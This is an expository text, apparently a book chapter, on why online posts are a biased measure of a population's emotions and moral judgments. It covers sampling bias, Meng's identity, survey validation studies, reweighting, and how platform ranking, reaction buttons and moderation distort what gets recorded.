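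The share of users that a program counts as angry is the share who feel angry multiplied by the share of those who say so in words the program recognizes. Suppose that 20% of American users are angry and half of them say so, while 50% of Japanese users are angry and a fifth of them say so. The program finds anger among 10% of users in both countries, although the share who are angry is two and a half times as high in Japan. With other numbers, the count could understate anger in the United States relative to Japan. The count alone can't reveal what share of angry users the program misses, so someone would have to ask a sample of users privately what they felt and compare the answers with what they posted.

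Measuring each country's angry posts against that country's own average can hide real differences in anger. The same correction worked in the experiment on faces because everyone drew from the same set of videos, so a lower average in Japan probably reflected a difference in how people display emotion. Online, people in each country react to different events. If Japan has a calm year and the United States has a bitter election, Americans really are angrier, and subtracting each country's average would remove the difference the researcher wanted to measure.

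## Who writes online, and whether their emotions match the whole population's

Even a perfect correction for how openly each culture shows anger would apply only to people who post. Most people who see an event post nothing about it, and about a quarter of humanity doesn't use the internet at all. Their absence makes the total wrong only if they feel differently from the people who post, and a statistical formula shows by how much.

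### From the whole population to the people who post

A count of reactions to the photograph of the dog in the hot car leaves out people who don't use the internet, people who have no account on the site, account holders who don't post, and people who post but not about this photograph.

The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 and that 2 billion do not. Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, breaks the figures down for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, 82% in urban areas and 63% in rural areas, and 79% among men and 74% among women. It is 86% among people aged 15 to 24 and 74% among all other ages, a group that includes small children. Few people are offline because of their opinions about dogs, but someone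 who keeps a dog to guard goats is less likely to be online than someone who keeps one as a pet, and may see the photograph differently.

English is also overrepresented on the open web. W3Techs, a company that surveys websites, has in recent years found English on about half of the sites whose language it can identify, roughly ten times its share of the world's native speakers. It finds Chinese on around 1%. That understates how much people write in Chinese, because much of that writing is in apps such as WeChat, but a researcher who collects open web pages will miss it too.

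Having an account is also very different from posting. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, measured this difference with a large online survey of Americans about politics and the pandemic. About 14% of the respondents volunteered a Twitter handle, and the researchers collected those accounts' posts.

| Group | People | Share of accounts |
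|---|---|---|
| Gave a valid Twitter handle | 15,160 | 100% |
| Had sent at least one tweet | 7,943 | 52% |
| Tweeted about Donald Trump | 3,323 | 22% |
| Tweeted about lockdowns | 2,668 | 18% |
| Tweeted about face masks | 1,816 | 12% |
| Tweeted about Covid vaccines | 1,338 | 9% |

The survey ran from April 2020 to February 2021, when nearly all Americans probably had an opinion about masks and the president. But nearly four in five of the account holders tweeted nothing about Trump, while those who did averaged 146 tweets each. It is normal for a minority of users to write most of the posts. The Pew Research Center reported in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets, and in 2024 that the most active quarter on TikTok made 98% of the public videos.

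Counting posts is therefore a poor way to count people. In *TED-On*, a guide to the errors in research on online records, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) warn that researchers can't treat each post in a collection as coming from a separate, independent person. Suppose ten people comment on the photograph. One writes 91 furious comments and the other nine write one calm comment each. Then 91% of the comments are furious, but only 10% of the people are. Averaging each person's comments first, and then averaging across people, removes this distortion, but it doesn't account for people who saw the photograph and didn't comment.

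Those people tend to have milder opinions. Joseph and colleagues had five team members read 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of the users and judge whether each writer was for, against or neutral. They then compared these judgments with the writers' own survey answers. In the survey, 44% of respondents with Twitter accounts were neutral about vaccines and 37% about lockdowns, but the readers almost never recognized neutral users as neutral from their tweets. They did much better with people who had taken a side. When they labelled a tweet as pro-Trump or anti-vaccine, for example, and the writer wasn't neutral, the label matched the survey more than 90% of the time.

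So a tweet shows fairly well which side a committed person is on, but tweets are a poor guide to how many people are uncommitted. Some tweets also expressed feelings that could mislead a reader about the writer's opinion. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling. Most of these came from exhausted parents, many of whom supported the lockdowns. A program that counted exhaustion as disapproval would have misclassified these supporters as opponents.

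### Meng's identity

It is tempting to think that these problems fade once the number of writers reaches the millions. In 2018 the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula that shows why they don't. If N is the size of the population and n the number of people whose reactions enter the record, then

error = data defect correlation × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation

The error is the average among the recorded people minus the average of the whole population. The data defect correlation is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person is recorded and the answer they would give. It is zero if the decision to write is unrelated to the reaction, and positive if people who would give higher answers, such as those reporting more anger, are more likely to write.

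The square root reflects the share of the population that is missing, so its size depends on which population is being studied. A million writers would include most of Estonia's population but only a tiny fraction of the world's. The standard deviation measures how much people's reactions vary.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each person is labeled 1 if they are recorded and 0 if not, and f = n/N is the share recorded. The average among the recorded people differs from the true average by the covariance between this label and the reaction, divided by f. The covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the label's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which equals √((N − n)/n). The derivation doesn't require a random or large sample, so the formula holds for any collection of posts.

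If everyone felt exactly the same way, the last term, the standard deviation, would be zero, and even a badly skewed sample would give the right answer. But anyone who uses this to defend the claim that emotional reactions are universal is assuming the agreement that the count was supposed to demonstrate.

Suppose that half of a population of 6 billion is angry about some act, that 60 million people in that population write about it, and that the data defect correlation is 0.01. The square root is √(5,940/60) = √99, or about 9.95, and the standard deviation of an evenly split yes-or-no answer is 0.5. The error is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.05, so about 55% of the people who write are angry, compared with 50% of the whole population.

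A random sample of 100 people would typically miss by the same amount, since its standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximate formula for this effective sample size, f/(1 − f) divided by the square of the correlation, which comes to about 101 here. The other 59,999,900 writers add almost nothing to the accuracy of the average.

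A correlation of 0.01 reflects only a small difference in behaviour. In this example, it arises if 11 of every 1,000 angry people write and 9 of every 1,000 others do. Real differences are probably larger. If angry people were three times as likely to write as everyone else, they would make up 75% of the people counted.

The usual margin of error does not account for nonrandom sampling, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For 60 million writers it is about a hundredth of a percentage point, so a researcher would report 55% with great confidence. Meng called this the big data paradox, in which more data from a biased sample makes researchers more confident in a wrong estimate.

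Collecting more posts would help only if the new writers were less skewed than the old ones. With 600 million writers and the same correlation of 0.01, the error would fall to 1.5 points. But if 55% of the writers were still angry, the error would stay the same and the correlation would rise to about 0.033.

A small bias that hardly matters in a study of one town can make nearly all the data useless in a study of humanity. In a town of 10,000 people where 100 write and the correlation is 0.01, the error is again 5 points, which is about what a random sample of 100 would give. The estimate from the world's 60 million writers is no more accurate than the estimate from the town's 100.

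### Vaccine surveys that missed by 17 points

Researchers can seldom check Meng's identity against real opinion data, because they don't know the true average. Covid-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses Americans received. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three surveys that asked adults whether they had had a first dose.

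The largest of three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among US adults, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, invited Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, overestimated it by 14 points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 respondents per wave, but its largest error was 4.2 points, in mid-May, and its margin of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

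The small poll recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. The big surveys left such people out or reached fewer of them. With roughly 250 million American adults, an error of 17 points in a sample of 250,000 corresponds to a data defect correlation of only about 0.01, the value in the worked example. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's estimate of the national vaccination rate in April 2021 was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The CDC's counts also had errors, but the researchers repeated the analysis assuming the counts were off by 5% or 10%, and errors of that size are too small to explain the 17-point gap.

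Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped design and run the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier draft in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination but disputed what follows from this. They had built it to detect sudden changes and to compare small areas, such as counties, and both required a large sample. A survey whose estimates are always 10 points too high can still show when a number rises and where it is highest.

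They tested this by ranking the states by vaccination rate. On 27 March 2021 the survey's ranking agreed poorly with the CDC's, and Bradley and colleagues had criticized the survey for this. Reinhart and Tibshirani pointed out that most adults weren't yet eligible for a vaccine, so the states barely differed and were hard to rank. In simulations, even a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well as the survey did that day. By early May the states had diverged, and the correlation between the two rankings reached 0.8. Over the same weeks the data defect correlation rose, which normally suggests that the data are getting worse. Reinhart and Tibshirani concluded that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose.

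They are right about rankings, and the final version of the critique also reports much better rankings for May. Their evidence on trends is weaker. Within each state, the survey's estimates rose along with the CDC's, with correlations mostly above 0.8. But the number of people who have had a first dose can only go up, so two measures of it will both rise even if one rises far too fast. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the increase.

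A trend is reliable if the bias stays the same, but this is harder to ensure with online outrage than with a survey that invites a new random sample of Facebook users every day, because a scandal brings in people who seldom post. If angry posts double in a week, the public may have become angrier, or more of the people who were already angry may have started posting.

### Moods in Britain and Austria

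Online emotion has nevertheless tracked a national survey better than these results might suggest. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey with more than 1.5 billion tweets that users in the United Kingdom posted between mid-2019 and mid-2021. Each week, the polling company YouGov asked about 2,000 people, chosen to match the population in demographic traits and politics, how they had been feeling.

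They measured emotion with a standard set of English word lists called LIWC and with a language model, RoBERTa, trained on tweets that people had labelled by emotion. They registered their hypotheses in advance and split the two years into a historical period, up to October 2020, and a later period for testing their predictions. The table shows the correlation between the weekly Twitter measure and the weekly survey, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

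| Feeling in the survey | Measure on Twitter | Historical period | Prediction period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Sadness word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Trained model | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Anxiety word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Trained model | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Positive word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Trained model | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Sadness is the clearest success, since both methods predicted it about equally well in both periods. Correlations for fear were even stronger in the historical period, but that period included the start of the pandemic, when fear rose steeply both on Twitter and in the survey, and one such spike can account for much of a correlation. Methods less sensitive to outliers gave comparable results, but in the calmer second period the trained model's correlation with fear was too weak to distinguish from zero.

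The list of positive words failed, contradicting one of the researchers' registered hypotheses. They suggested that the list is too general because it covers everything pleasant, not just happiness. The trained model, which detected joy, did much better. This is another reason to be cautious about the Hokkaido scores, which also relied on word lists.

Correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 are respectable for this kind of work. Garcia and colleagues compared them with weekly polls before the 2020 American presidential election. Two series of polls on the same question correlated at 0.66 for Joe Biden's support and 0.53 for Donald Trump's.

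They also corrected for gender. Men had written 63.9% of the tweets whose author's gender was known, so a simple average would have given men's feelings too much weight. Instead, the researchers computed each emotion separately for men and women and averaged the two. They could do this for only 55% of the tweets, because the other users' profiles didn't reveal a gender.

The tweets' match with the survey is surprising because British Twitter users differ from the population in age and politics as well as gender. Garcia and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that emotions have a biological basis, so they may depend less on demographics than opinions do. The other is that people on Twitter report the feelings of those around them. A woman who tweets that her mother is frightened of the virus adds her mother's fear to the data, even if her mother doesn't use Twitter. Tweets with sadness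 words were 75% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person, and tweets with fear words were 62% more likely. This fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, since a tweet that refers to a third person may be a complaint about a politician.

An Austrian study tested whether people who post online feel the same as those who only read. For 20 days in November 2020, the newspaper *Der Standard* asked visitors to its website how they felt. Visitors could answer without registering, so the survey included many who never posted. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) compared the 268,128 survey reports with 452,013 posts from the newspaper's discussion forum. The daily share of good moods in the survey correlated with the tone of the forum at 0.93.

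The researchers had also planned to compare the survey with Austrian tweets, and they found a correlation of 0.63. It rose to 0.90 when they used the following day's tweets instead. They reasonably suggested that news takes longer to reach Twitter, but they chose the one-day shift after seeing the data, so 0.63 is the fairer figure. The survey covered only readers of one newspaper who chose to answer, so it didn't represent Austria as a whole either. It also ran for less than three weeks, while Covid cases were rising and everyone had the same thing to worry about.

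In Britain, the negative word lists worked but the positive one failed. In the Austrian forum, the positive list worked, but the negative list's correlation with the share of good moods was 0.03, when it should have been clearly negative. Pellert and colleagues suspected that Austrians complain in dialect, which the German list didn't cover. Without a survey to check against, a researcher would not have known which list to trust.

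### Levels, other countries and moral approval

Neither study tested whether the amount of emotion online matches the amount in the population. A correlation shows only that two series rise and fall together. Suppose a survey finds that 20%, 25% and 30% of people are sad in three successive weeks, while 2%, 3% and 4% of tweets are sad. The correlation is a perfect 1, but nobody could work out from the tweets alone that 30% of people were sad in the third week. Tweet counts also can't show whether the British are sadder than the Austrians, for the same reason that they can't show whether Japan or the United States is angrier.

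To say that most people condemn an act, such as leaving a dog in a hot car, one has to know whether more than half of them do. A correlation with last month's mood doesn't show this.

The evidence also comes from two rich European countries where most people are online. In a country where only a third of people use the internet, those who write online may differ much more from the rest of the population. They may also be less able to report how people offline feel, because their own friends and relatives are more likely to be online.

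The surveys also asked people how they felt rather than what they thought was right. Most people were presumably sad or scared about the same things in 2020, since almost everyone saw the virus as bad. On moral questions, people with opposing views can feel the same emotion. A Briton angry about the lockdown and one angry with neighbours who ignored it would both have raised the measured level of anger. Garcia and colleagues contrasted emotions with public opinion, which earlier researchers had found difficult to track through the tone of social media.

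### Values in American states and in 32 countries

Values are closer to moral approval than moods are, and a few researchers have compared online text with surveys of values. Havaldar, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) did so with geolocated tweets in *Building Knowledge-Guided Lexica to Model Cultural Variation* and found a correlation with survey data, though *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* wrongly reports that they found none.

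One study used 1.5 billion tweets from 6 million users in the United States to estimate how collectivist or individualist each state is. Collectivism here means putting close ties and duties to one's own group first, and individualism means putting each person's rights and concerns first. A psychologist supplied starting words, such as *duties*, *loyal* and *shame* for collectivism and *humanity*, *equity* and *guilt* for individualism. A program added words with similar meanings, then removed any that were used less in counties where the rest of their list was used more.

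The researchers compared the scores with four measures of collectivism in the states: an earlier ranking, the share of households where old people live with children, religiosity, and bias toward one's own group. The collectivist words correlated with these measures at 0.36 to 0.47, and the individualist words, as expected, at −0.38 to −0.66. Two simpler methods measured collectivism poorly, which may have caused the misunderstanding. Labels from the language model GPT-3.5 had almost no correlation with the four measures. The psychologist's original collectivist words, without the program's changes, correlated at −0.03 to −0.35, so they tended to be more common in the less collectivist states.

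That last result shows that a word list can point in the wrong direction even when an expert chooses the words. For the successful lists, Havaldar and colleagues picked the settings that best matched the four measures, so the match would probably be looser on other measures. A correlation of 0.4 also accounts for only about 16% of the variation between states.

*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* trained a program to detect the ten values in Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security and benevolence, and applied it to Reddit. The paper also reports a negative result, but the program worked reasonably well within the United States. State forums tended to discuss tradition more where more people called themselves conservative in surveys (a correlation of 0.55) and where people were more religious (0.63). The program measured how often tradition came up, not whether people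 supported it.

The researchers then compared countries. For each of 32 countries, they took up to 2,000 posts and 2,000 comments in the local language from forums devoted to that country, machine-translated them into English, and compared the values expressed in them with the results of Schwartz's questionnaires. The average correlation over the ten values was −0.03. Tradition had the highest correlation, at 0.22, and benevolence the lowest, at −0.31. With only 32 countries, chance alone often produces correlations of that size, so there is no good evidence of a link for any of the ten values.

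They suggested that Reddit users differ from the people who fill in questionnaires, and that people react more hastily online. The method may also be at fault. The program had learned from English texts, mostly arguments and short scenarios, and machine translation may have distorted the posts. Or the questionnaires may be wrong about some countries.

Whatever the cause, online text has matched surveys in comparisons within a single country but failed to match them in comparisons between countries. Mississippi and Massachusetts share a language and a mix of popular websites, and the people who post probably differ from their neighbours in similar ways in both states. Indonesia and Iceland differ in all three respects. The failure between countries matters because finding out whether a value is universal requires comparing countries.

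### Reweighting

If some groups are underrepresented, a researcher can give their posts more weight. Garcia and colleagues did this when they weighted men and women equally. In general, the researcher estimates each writer's chance of being in the data and weights the writer by one divided by that chance. If one in 50 young men in a country writes and one in 500 old women does, each young man in the data counts 50 times and each old woman 500 times.

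Kawano and colleagues review such methods and describe two alternatives. A researcher can build a model that predicts people's answers from traits such as age and education, then use census data to apply it to the whole population. The researcher can also combine weighting with prediction, which gives a good estimate if either the weighting model or the prediction model is right.

All of these methods work only if the writers in each group feel the same, on average, as those who don't write. This is often false, because people write when they feel strongly. If angry old women write and calm ones don't, giving each writer a weight of 500 exaggerates anger in the estimate for the whole population.

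The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey shows how much bias can remain after weighting. In one wave in March 2021, people with no education beyond high school made up 14% of respondents, compared with 39% of American adults. The Bureau weighted the responses to bring their share up to 39%, and also weighted by age, sex, race and state. Two months later, the survey's estimate of vaccination was still 14 percentage points too high. The people who answered were presumably more willing to be vaccinated than people of the same age, race and education who did not respond.

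People who answer political polls can also differ from the whole population, even when they are selected to match it. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The survey company chose respondents who resembled, as closely as possible, a list of imaginary people matching the adult population. Trump voters were still underrepresented. Before weighting, the typical state-level error in his vote share was about 13 percentage points, compared with 5 for Kamala Harris. Each state's sample estimated Trump's share only as accurately as a random sample of 12 to 22 people would, whether it had 85 respondents or, as in Texas, 4,222.

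Chooi reduced the estimates' typical error from 13 points to 5 by assuming that the average data defect correlation for Trump voters in 2016 would be similar in 2024, then subtracting the error predicted by Meng's identity. This worked because the bias had stayed roughly the same for eight years and the 2016 election result had shown how large it was. There is no comparable measure of what share of humanity disapproves of an arranged marriage. Without an outside source of that kind, as Kawano and colleagues point out, researchers can't tell from the biased sample alone how large the correlation is.

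Reweighting also requires demographic information about the writers. Many users don't state their age or gender, and almost none state their education or income. Programs can guess these from a user's name, photograph and writing style, but every wrong guess gives that user the wrong weight.

Weighting works worst for groups that hardly post. Suppose that poor rural women make up 20% of a population but only 10 of its 10,000 writers. To represent their group, each of the ten needs a weight of 200, while everyone else gets about 0.8. If one of the ten is in a bad mood, the national estimate for anger rises by two percentage points. By the standard formula for the loss of precision from unequal weights, the 10,000 writers give an estimate about as precise as 246 equally weighted writers would. A poor rural woman who posts about politics or dogs is also probably unusual in her village. She may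 have had more schooling than her neighbours, or have a brother in the city who bought her the phone.

Weighting cannot correct for a group in which nobody writes. The researcher has to assume that its members feel like some other group, or admit that their reaction could be anything. Suppose a perfect survey of everyone online found that 80% condemned an act. With 24% of humanity offline, the share of all people who condemn it could be anywhere from 61%, if nobody offline does, to 85%, if everyone offline does. That would still be a majority. But if the only evidence comes from the 1% who write, and 80% of them condemn the act, the true share could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.8% unless the researcher makes assumptions about the other 99%.

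Surveys that include people who don't post would narrow the uncertainty more reliably. Interviewers could show the photograph of the dog to 1,000 randomly chosen adults in each of several countries, including people without internet access. If everyone agreed to take part, each country's figure would typically be within about 1.6 points of the truth. But many would refuse, and even the careful Axios–Ipsos poll was once 4.2 points off. Researchers could then compare the answers with each country's posts to see how far the posts differ from what its people feel, and use the posts to follow changes between rounds of interviews.

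## How platforms reward some emotions and discourage others

A site affects which reactions people can record, which ones bring them attention, and which ones they see from others before they write. These effects could make the total misleading even if everyone in the world had an account on the same site and commented once on the photograph of the dog in the hot car. Meng's formula would give an error of zero in that case, because nobody would be missing from the data. Weighting the posts wouldn't help, since it only changes how much each recorded reaction counts.

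### What the buttons allow

In 2016 Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions alongside its "like" button. It added none for shame, fear or relief, which are three of the ten classes in the Hokkaido group's lexicon. Counts of Facebook reactions therefore don't record shame in any country, even if users there feel it.

The buttons also merge reactions that people would describe differently. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation based on internal Facebook documents, reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked. Under the photograph, a reader who is furious with the dog's owner might click it, and so might one who thinks the photographer is shaming the owner unfairly.

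According to one of the documents, users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. The counts depend partly on how the buttons work and what people post, so they don't show that people feel love 26 times as often as anger. A like takes a single tap and the other reactions take an extra step, and people tend to post things they hope their friends will love.

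### What likes and shares teach

Likes and shares are also rewards, and people may learn to post whatever earns them. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this for moral outrage in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, usually with a wish to blame or punish someone. They trained a program to recognize it using 26,000 tweets that people had labelled, and the program matched the labels 75% of the time. They then ran it on 12.7 million tweets, the full posting histories of 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The rest, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines after a passenger was violently removed from an overbooked plane.

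The researchers compared the likes and shares that each user's outraged tweets received on one day with how much outrage the user posted the next day. They adjusted for how often the person tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had posted over the past week, and how much attention their other tweets received. If the feedback for outrage doubled, say from five likes and shares to ten, the user posted 2–3% more outrage the following day.

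That effect is small, and it was even smaller among people with a longer history on Twitter. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users may have already made larger adjustments when they were new, in which case the 2–3% understates the effect likes can have. The effect was also fairly specific to outrage. Feedback on negative tweets in general predicted more negative tweets only among the political users, and that link was weaker than the one for outrage.

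Users whose friends and followers held more extreme political views also expressed more outrage, even after the researchers accounted for how extreme the users' own views were. They responded less to likes and shares, perhaps because they could already see from their feeds what people in their network expected. But angry people may simply choose to follow other angry people. And the researchers couldn't measure outrage in the posts of 27 million friends and followers, so they used political extremity as a substitute.

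To separate a network's influence on people from their choice of network, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants joined a simulated Twitter network and scrolled through twelve political tweets. Some participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the others saw none. Over the next 30 rounds, they chose which of two tweets on the same subject to share, one outraged and one neutral, and saw how many likes it received. They could earn a larger bonus by collecting more likes.

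In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes in both networks. Before any feedback, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by about five to one, while those who had seen the calm feed favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. As the calm group learned from the likes, its odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% a round, compared with 4% in the other group. In the second experiment, likes favoured the kind of tweet each feed had shown, and people in the calm network learned to choose calm tweets. People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, depending on which the network rewards.

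These experiments show that people can learn which posts a network rewards when researchers tell them to and pay them for it, but not how far people would change what they post about a subject they care about. Both the experiments and the Twitter data also concern what people express, which Brady and colleagues distinguish from what people feel. If a user learns that expressing fury about hot cars earns likes, the number of angry posts will rise even if nobody has become angrier or changed their values.

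### Words that spread

A post's wording may also affect how widely it is shared. In 2017, Brady and another group of colleagues reported that each moral-emotional word in a tweet, such as *kill*, *protest* or *compassion*, was associated with about 20% more retweets. They studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result in the original data but not consistently in six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in two of the six and less in one, with no clear association in the other three. As a deliberately absurd comparison, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Higher counts predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and the counts fitted the data better than moral-emotional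 words alone in five of the six. Burton and colleagues concluded that large collections of tweets can contain meaningless correlations that pass the usual statistical tests, so such a correlation doesn't establish that moral language makes people share.

Later tests have mostly found the correlation again. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the study on 849,266 messages and found 15% more sharing per word. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, the figure was 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. At 12% per word, a post with three such words would get about 40% more shares than one with none. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, reanalyzed all nine older collections, using a language model to detect moral content. Moral content was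 associated with more sharing in seven, but the size of the effect varied from almost nothing to more than three times as many shares. They measured moral language in general, so their result supports the original claim only indirectly.

Burton and colleagues' objection to drawing causal conclusions still applies, because 27 pooled correlations can't show why people share. But whatever the cause, posts with moral-emotional words tend to be shared more, so a researcher who counts every retweet will find more moral emotion than one who counts each original post once.

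### One early vote

A comment's score can depend on luck. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a randomized trial on a Reddit-like news site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Some comments received one artificial upvote when they appeared, some received a downvote, and the rest served as a control group. Because they assigned the votes at random, any later difference between the groups could not be due to the quality of the comments.

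An artificial upvote on a comment made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. A downvote had no comparable effect, because other users corrected it. In a *Science* paper on social influence bias, Taylor (2013) calls this path dependence, meaning that a comment's score depends partly on which votes happened to come first.

If the first reader of a comment blaming the dog's owner happens to upvote it, the comment may end up with a much higher score than an equally persuasive one defending him. Condorcet's theorem assumes that people vote independently, but here earlier votes influence later ones. On this site the bias favoured approval, so a high score may overstate how many readers would have endorsed a comment without seeing its score.

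### What ranking shows

Before people can react to a post they have to see it, and on most large sites a ranking formula decides who does. Facebook's formula gave each reaction a weight, measured in likes. Merrill and Oremus trace how the weights changed:

| Period | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

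Under Facebook's 2017 weights, a post with 200 likes and 300 angry reactions would earn 1,700 points from them, compared with 1,200 for a post with 1,200 likes. Under the September 2020 weights, the first post would earn only 200. Real scores also depended on thousands of other signals. The Hokkaido group's weight of 1.3 for strong feelings only affected a score, while Facebook's weights also affected which posts people saw next and could therefore react to.

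The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often, so it did far more to promote posts. That is true of the site as a whole, but a weight of five still lifted a post that made people angry above one they merely liked. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. After the company cut the weight of anger to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. However, it changed other weights at about the same time, which may explain part of the improvement.

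Ranking can also change what people write. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts toward outrage because outrage drew comments and reactions, which helped posts do well under the new ranking.

Evidence from inside a company can't easily separate the effect of ranking from that of users' own choices, because anyone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any system. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem on Twitter, whose algorithm ranked tweets by engagement, meaning how likely users were to reply, retweet, linger or otherwise respond. In February 2023 the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets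 from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets from both sets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the chronological feed.

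Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less hostile, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side. Ranking tweets by stated preferences instead of engagement would make feeds calmer, but they would still lean toward each user's politics. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

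Ranking can change how people feel while they read. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. One group saw far fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and another saw more. In short surveys inside the feed, which measured anger on a scale of 0 to 100, the first group scored about 5 points lower than its control group, and the second scored about 5 points higher than its own. A survey after the experiment found no clear difference in emotions.

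The rearranged feeds did not measurably change how much people posted, so the experiment gives no evidence that ranking altered the record by changing what participants wrote. Hostile political posts did not attract more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts attracted more than other posts. It is therefore less certain that engagement ranking favours hostility itself, since it may partly favour political content.

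*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer experiment, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 Americans over six months around the 2024 election. On average, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These effects are tiny, but they show that the same redesign can have different results on different sites.

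Stray and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments in which Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed or stopped seeing reshared posts. Neither change affected polarization. A 2026 study that switched X users between feeds also found no effect on polarization. Ranking seems to strongly affect what people see, briefly affect their mood, and only weakly affect their attitudes. Someone who infers values from a feed is therefore relying on what ranking changes most. However, the newer experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most, and none of the experiments changed the incentives of writers and politicians. Changing everyone's feed could have larger effects.

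### What moderation removes

A researcher who collects comments a day after people write them will miss those that moderators have deleted, and usually can't find out how many there were. Suppose a post gets 60 angry comments and 40 calm ones, and moderators delete 30 of the angry ones for threats or insults. The researcher will find that about 43% of the comments are angry, when the original share was 60%.

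Sites can also hide posts without deleting them. Merrill and Oremus report that in April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, while its ranking formula still counted each of those reactions as four likes. The documents don't make clear how much the company used it. Demotion could also fail, because a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after Facebook halved their scores.

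Some filters target moral outrage. Many sites moderate comments with Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. Experimental versions can also detect moral outrage. One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested used these scores to move outraged posts down and compassionate or well-reasoned ones up. It was one of only two rankings that produced a statistically significant drop in polarization on its own.

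A calmer site may be better for its users but make it harder to study what they object to. A Facebook employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. If a filter hid such posts, researchers using a program to analyze the rest could conclude that the population had few complaints about its government.

### What readers take to be normal

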